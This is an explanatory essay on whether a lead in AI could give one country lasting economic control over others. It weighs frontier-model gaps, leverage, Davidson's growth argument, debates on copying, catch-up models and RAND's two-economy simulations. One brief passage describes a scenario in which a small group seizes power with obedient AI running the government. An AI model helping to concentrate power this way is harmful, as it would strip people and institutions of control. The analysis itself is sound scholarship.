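# Could a lead in AI give one country lasting control over drug development, food, education and the economy?

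## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Many politicians and technology investors believe that the country with the best artificial intelligence (AI) will gain lasting power over other countries' economies, including their medicine, farming and schooling. Most of them have the United States and China in mind, because companies in those two countries build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. A country's AI lead is how far ahead its most capable systems are of the next best country's, usually measured in months.

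Vladimir Putin gave the best-known version of the claim in September 2017, when he told Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". He also called a monopoly "strongly undesirable" and promised that Russia would share its know-how if it led. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) points out that his remarks were not quite the Russian plan for conquest that some outlets reported.

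The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla made the economic version of the claim in March 2026. In an interview transcribed in Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he said that whoever wins the AI race "will win the economic race" and, with it, the race for socioeconomic power and influence in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Europe. Khosla has a financial stake in the outcome, as he was the first institutional investor in OpenAI, according to Gordon (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*. He invested $50 million in 2019 at a valuation of $1 billion, and by March 2026 the company was valued at $780 billion. Khosla says that the worry came first and that he backed OpenAI partly because he did not want China to "dominate us with their AI". That may well be true, but the policy he argues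 for, fast American development with little regulation, also favors his investments.

The claim can express a hope for one's own country or a fear of a rival, and Khosla's version does both. The fear also exists in China, where *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a commentary in the state magazine Beijing Review, raises the worry that technological rivalry could "harden into domination". This kind of prediction is not new. Gulf News' *The next space race is artificial intelligence* recalls Lyndon Johnson, then the US Senate majority leader, warning that the winner of the space race would gain "control, total control, over the Earth". The United States reached the moon first but gained no such control. Johnson's error is weak evidence about AI, though, because rockets were never expected to do most of the world's work.

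### Who leads in late 2026

American companies lead in AI by a matter of months, judging by frontier models, the most capable at a given time. The research institute Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index, found that every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier.

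Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi had finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on users' votes, while costing 40% less. The headline overstates the result, since Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June. Kimi was also far behind the best American models on hacking tasks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average.

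Percentages are even harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put it at 9% in May and about 3% in October. The two series clearly measure different things, and neither can be converted into months, let alone money. The same article in China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who puts the gap at two to three months.

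The American lead in released models seems to have been between two and eight months in autumn 2026, and larger in some fields, such as hacking. The real lead is probably a little longer, because companies do not release everything they have. In April, for instance, Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model only to selected organisations.

The United States has a much bigger advantage in compute, the capacity to train and run AI, which comes mainly from specialised chips in data centres. It has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China has just over 14%, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *China vs US* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera explainer. But many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone with suitable hardware can download the trained parameters and run the model without asking its maker. The best open-weight models trail the best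 closed ones by only a few months, according to Epoch AI's 2026 figures.

The US and China may have different goals for AI. Kyle Chan, testifying to the US Congress in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the economically valuable work people can do. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity, which improves many sectors but needs complementary changes in each. If AI behaves like electricity, the best model is only one of several things a country needs, and a country that reorganises its factories and hospitals well can do better than the country that built the model. But if AGI arrives, AI can supply many of the other things too.

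The claim is about states, but companies own the models. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Vision of Humanity lists equity stakes, a share of the revenue from strategic exports, and regulation as ways governments can influence companies on their soil. But the companies do not simply carry out national policy. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to weaken its safety restrictions for military and intelligence use, and Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its products. Companies also withhold products on their own initiative. Gordon notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its flagship models in mainland China. So an American company's lead becomes American power only if the US government can direct what the company sells and to whom, as it tried to do with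 the restrictions on foreign access in June 2026.

### Wealth, sales, influence and control

Khosla treats winning "the economic race" and having power over other regions as a single outcome. There are at least four different outcomes, and a country can achieve any of them without the others.

A country can be the richest without leading in AI if it makes better use of systems that others built. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) argues that the United States and China "will not necessarily become the largest economic beneficiaries", because using AI is fairly independent of developing it. Microsoft's figures for the second half of 2025 support this so far. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top in the share of people using generative AI, while the United States ranked 24th. In the same interview, Khosla himself made a claim about users that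 is much easier to defend: "those who use AI will clearly beat those who don't".

Selling the most is a separate kind of lead. China Daily reports that in the 30 days to early October 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Two other Chinese models came third and fourth. Low prices explain part of this, and customers can switch to other models. If a model is open-weight, the seller also can't withdraw copies that customers have already downloaded.

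Influence means using things like technical standards or the values built into a product to shape choices that other people still make for themselves. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media expects hosting the top AI companies to put a country at the forefront of debates about standards. Such influence is real and worth having, and Khosla's argument relies heavily on it. He told Quartz that the winner's economic influence would bring influence on "politics, policy, and ideology", and he has made a similar argument about AI tutors supplied to other countries.

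Control is the power to decide what happens in a sector of another country, against that country's wishes. A government would have it if it could force a foreign health ministry to ration a medicine, or foreign schools to change what they teach, and the people there could do nothing about it. Control is much harder to achieve than wealth, sales or influence, and most of the evidence offered for the strong claim is evidence for one of those three.

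A lead in AI could give a country control through leverage. The leader's leverage over another country depends on how much that country would lose if it were cut off and switched to the best substitute, compared with how much the leader would lose by cutting it off. For example, a country's output might be 100 without AI, 105 with the leader's AI, and 104 with the best alternative, perhaps a rival's model or one that anyone can download. If the leader cut the country off, the country's output would fall from 105 to 104. The threat therefore puts only about 1% of output at risk, even though AI adds 5%.

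These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The Council on Foreign Relations cites two estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, while Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that AI models could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Both estimates predate the current models.

The customer loses much more if the substitute is worse. If it adds only 1 instead of 4, the cut-off reduces output by nearly 4%. A follower can also keep pace in relative terms and still become more exposed as AI does more of the work. If AI comes to add 50 to the same economy and the substitute adds 40, the substitute is still four-fifths as good, but losing access now reduces output from 150 to 140, a fall of almost 7%. If switching systems takes a year, the country could lose most of AI's contribution during that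 year and only the small difference afterwards, so the supplier would have strong leverage in a crisis but little over a decade.

A supplier that cuts off a customer loses the sales, and its other customers start looking for an alternative in case they are next. The target may also be able to retaliate. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for advanced AI chips, relies heavily on China for critical minerals and other inputs, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. China needs the chips, so each government can hurt the other, which limits what either can demand. Even a loss of 7% of output gives the supplier control only if the target government would rather give in than accept the loss.

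### The five links

A lead in AI could give one country lasting control over another's drug supply, food, schools or economy only if all of the following were true at once.

1. The lead persists or grows. A gap of a few months has to stay open for years, or widen. The evidence here comes from growth theory, which asks whether AI that improves AI could make one economy pull away, and from a formal model by the research organisation RAND of when a follower can catch up. Khosla expects the company with the best model to change "probably every six months". That need not trouble the claim if the title only passes from one American company to another.

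2. The lead makes the leader much better in the sector concerned. A better model has to mean better medicines, harvests or lessons, and by a wide margin. It may not, if clinical trials, growing seasons or the supply of teachers set the pace. The history of steam, electricity and computing is relevant, as are the practical workings of each sector.

3. Other countries cannot copy the leader's AI or find a substitute. In Semafor's *Vinod Khosla on how AI will 'free humanity'*, Khosla said that Rwanda cannot afford its own AI and that "even Brazil" cannot. He may be right about the cost of building a frontier model. But a country that wants to avoid dependence on the leader does not have to build one. It needs a good enough model from somewhere else and the compute to run it, so the spread of open-weight models and the value of having the very best one are what count.

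4. The leader's government can withhold the technology, and chooses to. The US controls on chip sales to China since late 2022 and the access restrictions of June 2026 are the main cases to study. Withholding can also defeat itself. Gordon suggests that the chip controls may have jump-started China's push for self-reliance, because they led Chinese companies to invest more in making their own.

5. All of this lasts for decades. Khosla put the horizon at 25 years when he spoke to Fortune in 2023, and at two decades in his essay *What is at stake in this AI based techno-economic war*. Past technologies offer some guide to how long a leading country keeps its advantage. In the individual sectors, much depends on whether dependence outlives the technical lead, for instance through patents, or because replacing a system that everyone already uses is slow and expensive.

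The five links are not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each its own probability and multiply them together. If AI took over AI research and each advance sped up the next, that one change would increase the lead, leave the substitutes further behind, and extend the advantage to more sectors. Without something like that, a lead of a few months would have to survive decades of copying, and it is hard to see how it would. The strong version of the claim therefore depends heavily on whether AI could make one economy grow so fast that the others never catch up.

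## Could one economy outgrow all the others?

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "decisive strategic advantage", a large enough lead in technology and other areas "to achieve complete world domination". The obvious route is military. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers whether economic growth alone could be enough. He argues that the leader in AI could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone, though he calls the argument speculative and attaches a large condition to it.

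Countries' output has grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative size stays the same. If the US economy is eight times the size of the British one and both double, the US economy will still be eight times as large.

AGI could change this because it would let a country turn output into labour. Today a rich country can buy more machines, but it needs people to work them and can't quickly add more people. If AI and robots could do all the work, including physical work, a country could spend its output on chips and robots, which would produce more output to spend on more of them. That loop alone gives fast growth at a steady rate, and if every country had it, shares of world output would still stay fixed. If the AI and robots also do research, growth accelerates because each generation of machines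 is better as well as more numerous. A bigger economy then grows faster than a smaller one.

### The formula

Davidson illustrates this with an equation for hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises in step with output:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size drives growth. The growth rate is k times current output, so it doubles when output doubles. Suppose k is 0.001, the leader starts with an output of 25 and the follower starts with 20.

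| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's output as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 2.5% | 20 | 2% | 1.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 5% | 33 | 3.3% | 1.5 |
| 30 | 100 | 10% | 50 | 5% | 2 |
| 36 | 250 | 25% | 71 | 7.1% | 3.5 |
| 39 | 1,000 | 100% | 91 | 9.1% | 11 |

The follower does well by any normal standard, with its output more than quadrupling in 39 years. It grows along the same path as the leader, ten years later, so its output reaches 50 in year 30 instead of year 20. But with that constant ten-year lag, the leader's output goes from 25% more than the follower's at the start to eleven times as much in year 39.

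In year 40 the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that frictions and physical limits usually slow this kind of growth into an S-curve long before then. The formula also leaves out trade and copying, and it treats all output as interchangeable, although services such as haircuts can't be turned into chip factories. Both countries in the example have AGI from the first day, and the leader pulls away because its economy is larger. A lead in AI therefore matters here only if it helps a country become the largest economy.

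Hyperbolic growth has some historical support. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 finding that growth over the very long run had been roughly proportional to population size. That finding is about humanity as a whole, and it fails badly for individual countries. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, in *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D*, give China a third of world output in 1820 and the United Kingdom 5%. Over the next 50 years, British output nearly tripled while China's fell by about a sixth. This doesn't refute Davidson, because China in 1820 could not use its output to make more workers, but it does mean that his argument rests on theory, with little support from the historical record of individual countries.

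### Would growth accelerate at all?

Most economists don't expect one economy to outgrow all the others. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed economists, AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public between October 2025 and February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The median economist forecast US growth of 2.5% a year. Even in a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5% in 2050. At that rate output doubles every 20 years, but Davidson's argument requires it to double every couple of years.

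*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, summarises the economists' reasons. Electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Populations are ageing, and trade wars may get worse. Some economists also noted that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth.

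There is also a theoretical reason, which economists call weak links. If a product needs 100 hours of human work and AI takes over 99 of them, the remaining hour is a bottleneck that limits the rise in output per human hour to at most a hundredfold, however good the AI gets. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports a result by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti that automation leads to explosive growth only if it removes every weak link, and argues that the last one will be people checking the AI's work. But according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and three co-authors have since built a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if task automation advances fast enough.

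A hundredfold rise would still be enormous, so a bottleneck could prevent endless acceleration and yet leave plenty of room for one country to pull ahead. The forecast of 3.5% also looks low for a world in which robots can work in any factory. Regulation and slow construction could hold growth down for some years after such robots arrived, but it's hard to see them doing so until 2050. The economists were unsure, and their typical 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. Faster AI progress since the survey would not necessarily change their minds, because Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about when it would arrive.

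### Trade and the need for half the world

If growth does accelerate, countries that trade freely will grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it tried to pull ahead alone, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. A country with that share could stop trading and still outgrow the rest, which would let it demand good terms for continuing to trade.

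He thinks the United States could plausibly outgrow all the others, based on Britain's eightfold rise from 1% of world output in 1500 to 8% in 1900. The ratio of American output to the rest of the world's is now 1 to 3. An eightfold rise in that ratio would make it 8 to 3, giving the United States a little over 70% of world output. The same calculation raises China's share from 20% to two-thirds.

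The 70% figure is fine as an illustration but a weak forecast, because the eightfold rise behind it took 400 years and most of it had little to do with the industrial revolution. Maddison's figures put Britain's share of world output at 1.1% in 1500, 2.9% in 1700, 5.2% in 1820 and 9.1% in 1870. If the United States outgrew the rest of the world by as much as Britain did between 1700 and 1870, its share would reach about 51%, barely more than half. Matching Britain's growth from 1820 to 1870 would take it to only 37%. Britain could also multiply its share by selling to a world many times its size, and a country that already produces a quarter of world output has less room to do that.

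A bloc of countries could reach half of world output more easily than a single country could. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia together already produce just over 50%.

But a bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. Imagine 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to their partners, and anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, that members could use AI to make binding commitments, or that they might take the risk anyway. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

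America's allies have more reason to worry than this suggests. The United States produces about half of the bloc's output. If its lead in AI made it grow even slightly faster than its partners, it would soon be able to outgrow them too.

No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes many steps spread across the world and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML that nobody else can easily replace. Davidson accepts that a sudden break in trade would be very costly, and imagines it cutting every country's output to a third. If the United States started with more than half of world output, it would still have more than half afterwards. With its output doubling every year, it would make up the loss in about 19 months. He thinks it more likely that countries would separate gradually, or that the others would accept American terms to avoid the break.

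This example is weak because it assumes the break hurts everyone equally. The rest of the world would keep ASML and the Taiwanese chip factories, while the United States would have to replace them. If US output fell by more than everyone else's, it could drop back below half of the world total, and the rest of the world could then outgrow the United States.

### Copying

The only objection Davidson finds fairly convincing is that other countries can study and copy the technologies the leader has to discover. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the 20th century.

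AI has been easy to copy so far. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in 2024, it published a graph showing that the model performed better when it spent more computation on each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Competitors can also train their own models on the answers of any model a company sells access to, which is called distillation. Buyers can take apart a robot or a phone to learn how it works.

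To stop this, the American government would have to prevent its own companies from selling many of their best products abroad. Each sale makes the buyer and the seller richer, but the buyer's country also learns from it, which the seller has no reason to care about. Blocking the sales would make the United States poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share of the world economy later. Davidson doubts that the country is coordinated enough to do this, and thinks many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies.

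He therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block the spread of technology. He sees two ways that might happen. A small group could seize power, with obedient AI running the government for it, and deliberately pursue dominance. Or the United States and its allies could extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He considers the second more likely, but it would leave a group of countries ahead, and most versions of the claim are about one country.

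Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, thinks copying would have a much weaker effect than this. In a reply to Davidson, he argued that people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed. If AI did the research and one country was advancing at 100 times the normal pace, its rivals would still need months to understand each new product, and by then the product would be out of date. He also argued that leaks would largely stop, because no human would know the important secrets and a company can stop its AI systems from talking more easily than it can silence a whole industry.

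Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought that imitators learn much less from spying than from what companies sell and publish. He also saw no reason why AI would speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with the finished product.

Davidson and Kokotajlo made different assumptions about the AI other countries would have. Davidson assumed it would be powerful, whether they built it themselves or bought it from American companies. Kokotajlo assumed they would have nothing comparable until it was too late. If AI progress ran at 100 times the normal pace, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson conceded that in an intelligence explosion that fast, with AI speeding up its own improvement, German companies using Chinese AI six months behind the leader might well fail to keep up. But he expected software progress to stall eventually.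 Countries that were behind would then catch up in AI, and if the world still had years of building robots and factories ahead, they could take part.

Much depends on how quickly robots and factories could make more of themselves. Suppose the United States owns a quarter of the world's physical capital, in line with its share of output, and other countries' capital stays constant while it is ahead. US capital would have to triple to match the rest of the world's. If it doubled once a year, which is Davidson's rough estimate for the period soon after AGI, that would take about 19 months. To get there within a lead of eight months, the top of the current range, it would have to double about every five months, and faster in practice because other countries would keep growing. Davidson has since said that doubling could be faster by the end of an intelligence explosion, and Kokotajlo expects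 it to be, but no factory built so far comes close to reproducing itself at such speeds.

### Who would own the factories?

Even if America had a long lead in AI, the new industry might be built elsewhere. AI supplies thinking, which is most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. Davidson imagines American AI showing German workers how to convert German factories to make robots. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots, also in Germany. The German firms might keep most of the profit if several American AI companies competed for the business, but an American company with a monopoly could take most of it.

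Kokotajlo accepted that the factories would be abroad but didn't think this would help the host countries much. He pointed out that European colonisers also built mines, railroads and plantations on African, American and Indian soil, sometimes through peaceful trade. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but answered that whatever a factory in Germany produces is German output, which the German government can tax no matter who owns the factory. Kokotajlo agreed that host countries would collect a substantial share, as long as the country with the most powerful AI allowed them to tax.

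Whether it had to allow them would depend on leverage. Germany could tax an American-owned factory or even seize it, but the owner could switch off the AI that runs it. That threat would be weak if Germany could run the factory nearly as well on a Chinese or open-weight model. If no other model could do the job, the factory's robots would sit idle, and the United States would have something much closer to control.

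### What a delay does

A country that adopts technology later can also fall further behind in income as growth speeds up. Suppose a follower adopts each new technology three years after the leader and otherwise grows just as fast. If growth is 2% a year, the leader's income is about 6% higher than the follower's. If growth is 30% a year, the same three-year delay makes the leader's income about 120% higher.

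By the same calculation, if one whole economy ran eight months behind another, the leader's output would be about 1% higher at today's growth rates, 19% higher if output grew by 30% a year, and 256 times as high if output doubled every month. A lead in AI models is not the same as a lead in output, because putting a new model to work across an economy takes far longer than releasing it. Still, the speed of growth matters far more to the claim than whether the lead is two months or eight.

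Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) applies this reasoning to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Coefficient Giving is a large philanthropic funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy. The paper's two main assumptions are that AI makes the richest economies grow faster and that poorer countries get the same boost after a delay.

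The post gives four reasons for the delay. Rich countries do more of the office work that AI can already do. Poor countries have less money for machines and pay higher interest on loans. They also have less reliable electricity and fewer managers who know how to reorganise a firm. Finally, automation saves less money where wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not if it replaces a worker in Malawi who costs $2,000.

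In the central scenario, the richest economies automate all their work over 15 years, and their growth rises from 2% to 18% a year. Slow-adopting countries lag by ten years. In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) starts from the internet, personal computers and mobile phones, which reached slow-adopting countries about six to eight years after fast-adopting ones, and adds a few years because technologies take longer to come into wide use. He bases this on *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, in which Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that new technologies now reach poor countries sooner than they used to, but that the gap in how heavily countries use them has grown.

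The income gap depends on the boost multiplied by the delay. Growth rises by 16 percentage points and the delay is ten years, so the gap is a factor of e^(0.16 × 10), or about 4.95. After 25 years, the average income in these countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Each year taken off the delay is worth about $42.6 trillion in present value, more than a third of the world's current annual output.

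These numbers depend heavily on the strongest assumptions. The 18% comes from a published scenario in which the economy ends up investing 56% of its output, and Latham-Proença says he adopted the figure and did not estimate it himself. If AI automates only half the work people now do, growth peaks at 7.7% and the gap shrinks from nearly fivefold to about 1.8-fold. If the delay is instead halved to five years and nothing else changes, the gap shrinks to 2.2-fold. The model also leaves out trade and movement of capital, either of which could widen or narrow the gap.

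The basic point still holds, since any delay sets a country back further when growth is faster. But the model puts China among the leaders, so it shows one group of countries leaving another behind. A country in the second group could end up several times poorer than it might have been and still be free to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. That would be a disaster for its people, but no single foreign power would control that country.

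After the transition to AI, the gap between the leader and its followers depends on growth in the leading economies. If growth stays high everywhere, the gap stops widening but never closes. If the boost from AI fades, the followers catch up because they still have some of their own boost to come. If growth keeps accelerating, the gap keeps widening. Poorer countries could also grow faster than rich ones after the transition, as Japan and China once did. But Coefficient Giving thinks this would require growth to come from ideas that anyone can copy, and much of the gain from AI may lie in expensive machines. RAND has simulated when followers can still catch up and when the leader gains a "decisive economic advantage".

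### Making a lead permanent

The leading country in Davidson's scenario faces the same problem. Once it reaches the limits of technology, its growth slows and the others eventually catch up. Davidson suggests that it could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it is still ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might be able to claim 90% of the energy in the solar system and keep that share after losing its technical lead.

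This would lock in dominance that a country already had, but it's doubtful that a country could gain dominance this way. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of the new resources, unless the first to arrive could take nearly everything. Davidson leaves open whether that would be possible.

Even 90% of world output might not give a country control over the others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States still cannot dominate either country, largely because both have nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, though, so a much richer country might still have leverage over them.

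## When a lead widens and when it closes: a model of two economies

RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model of two economies to find out when a head start in AGI becomes such an advantage and when it fades. The two economies start out equal except that one has a head start of between three months and two years, whereas Davidson's argument began with one country already larger than the others.

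The model's main result is a gap in income per person, which Sytsma says is not the same as the power to coerce. The model can therefore help us assess whether an AI lead would grow and last, but not whether the leader would control anything in the follower's economy.

### Three gaps that feed each other

The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower, each of which can be a single country or a bloc. The technology gap, Δx, is how much more productive the leader's technology makes each unit of labour. The deployment gap, Δz, is how much more labour the leader has per person, counting people and AI together, because it uses AI more widely. The hardware gap, Δh, is how much more capacity the leader has for running AI. All three are natural logarithms of ratios, so 0 means the two sides are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

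The technology gap changes each year by

dΔx/dt = φ + λx·Δx + β·(the smaller of Δz and Δh)

φ is the leader's head start, which fades once its set period ends. λx is the effect of the gap on its own growth. If λx is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. If λx is positive, the leader's better technology helps it improve faster still, as in an intelligence explosion. β stands for learning by doing, the data and experience a country gains by running more AI. Only AI that the leader has the hardware to run counts towards this.

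The deployment gap changes by

dΔz/dt = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(Δz − Δh, when that is positive)

ξ is again a temporary head start. ρ measures how far better technology leads to wider use, because a more reliable system is worth using in more places. λz is always negative and measures how fast the follower's firms catch up in adopting AI. The last term applies when the leader wants to run more AI than its hardware allows, and τ is how hard the shortage holds it back.

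The hardware gap changes by

dΔh/dt = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

ψ is the head start in hardware, and λh, also negative, is how fast the follower closes the gap by building its own. Δy is the income gap, and μ measures how much of the leader's extra income turns into extra chips and data centres.

Income also depends on ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. If investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful, the income gap is Δx + Δz. If investment responds slowly, the gap still opens but takes longer.

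### The test when hardware is plentiful

Suppose that the head start is over and the leader has all the hardware it wants. The first two equations now depend only on each other:

dΔx/dt = λx·Δx + β·Δz

dΔz/dt = ρ·Δx + λz·Δz

To see where the gaps are heading, look for a pattern in which both grow at the same rate, s. The left-hand sides are then s·Δx and s·Δz, which gives (s − λx)·Δx = β·Δz and (s − λz)·Δz = ρ·Δx. Multiplying these two together and cancelling Δx·Δz leaves

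(s − λx)(s − λz) = β·ρ

This is a quadratic equation in s. Its two solutions add up to λx + λz, and their product is λx·λz − β·ρ. Any path the gaps can take is a mixture of the two patterns, so the gaps close only if both solutions are negative. Two real numbers are both negative exactly when their sum is negative and their product is positive, so the test is

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

The first condition means that, on balance, the gaps shrink on their own. The second means that copying and adoption work faster than the loop in which better AI gets used more and wider use makes it better. A positive λx always fails the test because λz is negative, which makes λx·λz negative, while β·ρ can't be negative.

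Sytsma illustrates the range of outcomes with a few made-up cases. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and leads fade. λx and λz are each −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. λx and λz sum to −0.5, and their product, 0.0625, is far larger than β·ρ, which is 0.005, so the gaps close. Even the slower of the two patterns halves in about four years.

In the "development flywheel", leads also wear off quickly, with λx and λz both at −0.2, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The sum of λx and λz is still negative, at −0.4, but their product is only 0.04 while β·ρ is 0.81, so the gaps widen without any intelligence explosion. One solution for s is 0.7, which doubles the logarithm of the gap every year. A leader that was 10% ahead would be 21% ahead after one year, 47% ahead after two, and more than 20 times ahead after five.

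With the flywheel, a lead can reinforce itself even while rivals copy it, but this requires learning effects that nobody has observed. If β were 0.9, a country whose use of AI gave it twice its rival's effective workforce would improve its technology by 87% a year relative to the rival from that experience alone. The learning also might not stay in the country that uses the AI. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, for example, use AI heavily, but much of the learning goes to the foreign companies that supply the models.

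### When hardware is scarce

Running AI takes chips, data centres and electricity, and a leader can run short of them. Its ambitions for wider use then make no difference, and what it learns depends on the hardware it has. If investment responds quickly, the gaps in technology and hardware drive each other:

dΔx/dt = λx·Δx + β·Δh

dΔh/dt = μ·Δx + (λh + μ)·Δh

These have the same form as before, so by the same method, the gaps close if λx + λh + μ is negative and λx·(λh + μ) is greater than β·μ. The loop now includes money. Higher income pays for more hardware, which runs more AI, which improves the technology and raises income again.

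Scarce hardware can help or hurt the follower. In Sytsma's "stable gap" case, it helps. All three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With plentiful hardware the gaps would widen, because λx·λz (0.0225) is less than β·ρ (0.08). With scarce hardware they close, because λx·(λh + μ) (0.015) is greater than β·μ (0.01), but halving them would take about 30 years. A lead can therefore last for decades without reinforcing itself if copying is slow.

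Now suppose the leader puts twice as much of its extra income into hardware, so that μ is 0.1. The figures become 0.0075 and 0.02, and the gaps widen. The shortage that held the leader back now protects it, because the follower is poorer and can't add hardware as fast. In an extreme example from Sytsma, the leader's income is a hundred times the follower's, and the leader spends a tenth of it on hardware. The follower would then need ten years of its entire output to match one year of the leader's hardware spending.

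This part of the model fits the rivalry between the United States and China quite well, since the American lead in compute is far larger than the American lead in models. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's can close a gap in capability but leave the gaps in deployment and infrastructure open. That's true, but Chinese models are still only months behind, which is evidence against a strong hardware loop.

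### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each run simulated 20 years. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, each with fast and slow investment.

| Parameter | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| λx, self-effect of the technology gap | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; for positive values, estimates of what automating AI research would do |
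| λz, catching up in deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 | Mainly the spread of smartphones |
| λh, catching up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Building times for chip factories and data centres |
| μ, income turned into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | From today's spending to a wartime effort |
| β and ρ, learning and wider use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| τ, effect of a hardware shortage | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

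Between 20% and 24% of the runs converged, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. Between 39% and 62% ended with the leader's income at least a hundred times the follower's.

| Head start | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

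A hundredfold gap is enormous. In the previous section's robot example, the worker in Seattle costs only about 32 times as much as the worker in Malawi. For two economies that start level to end up a hundredfold apart in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower throughout.

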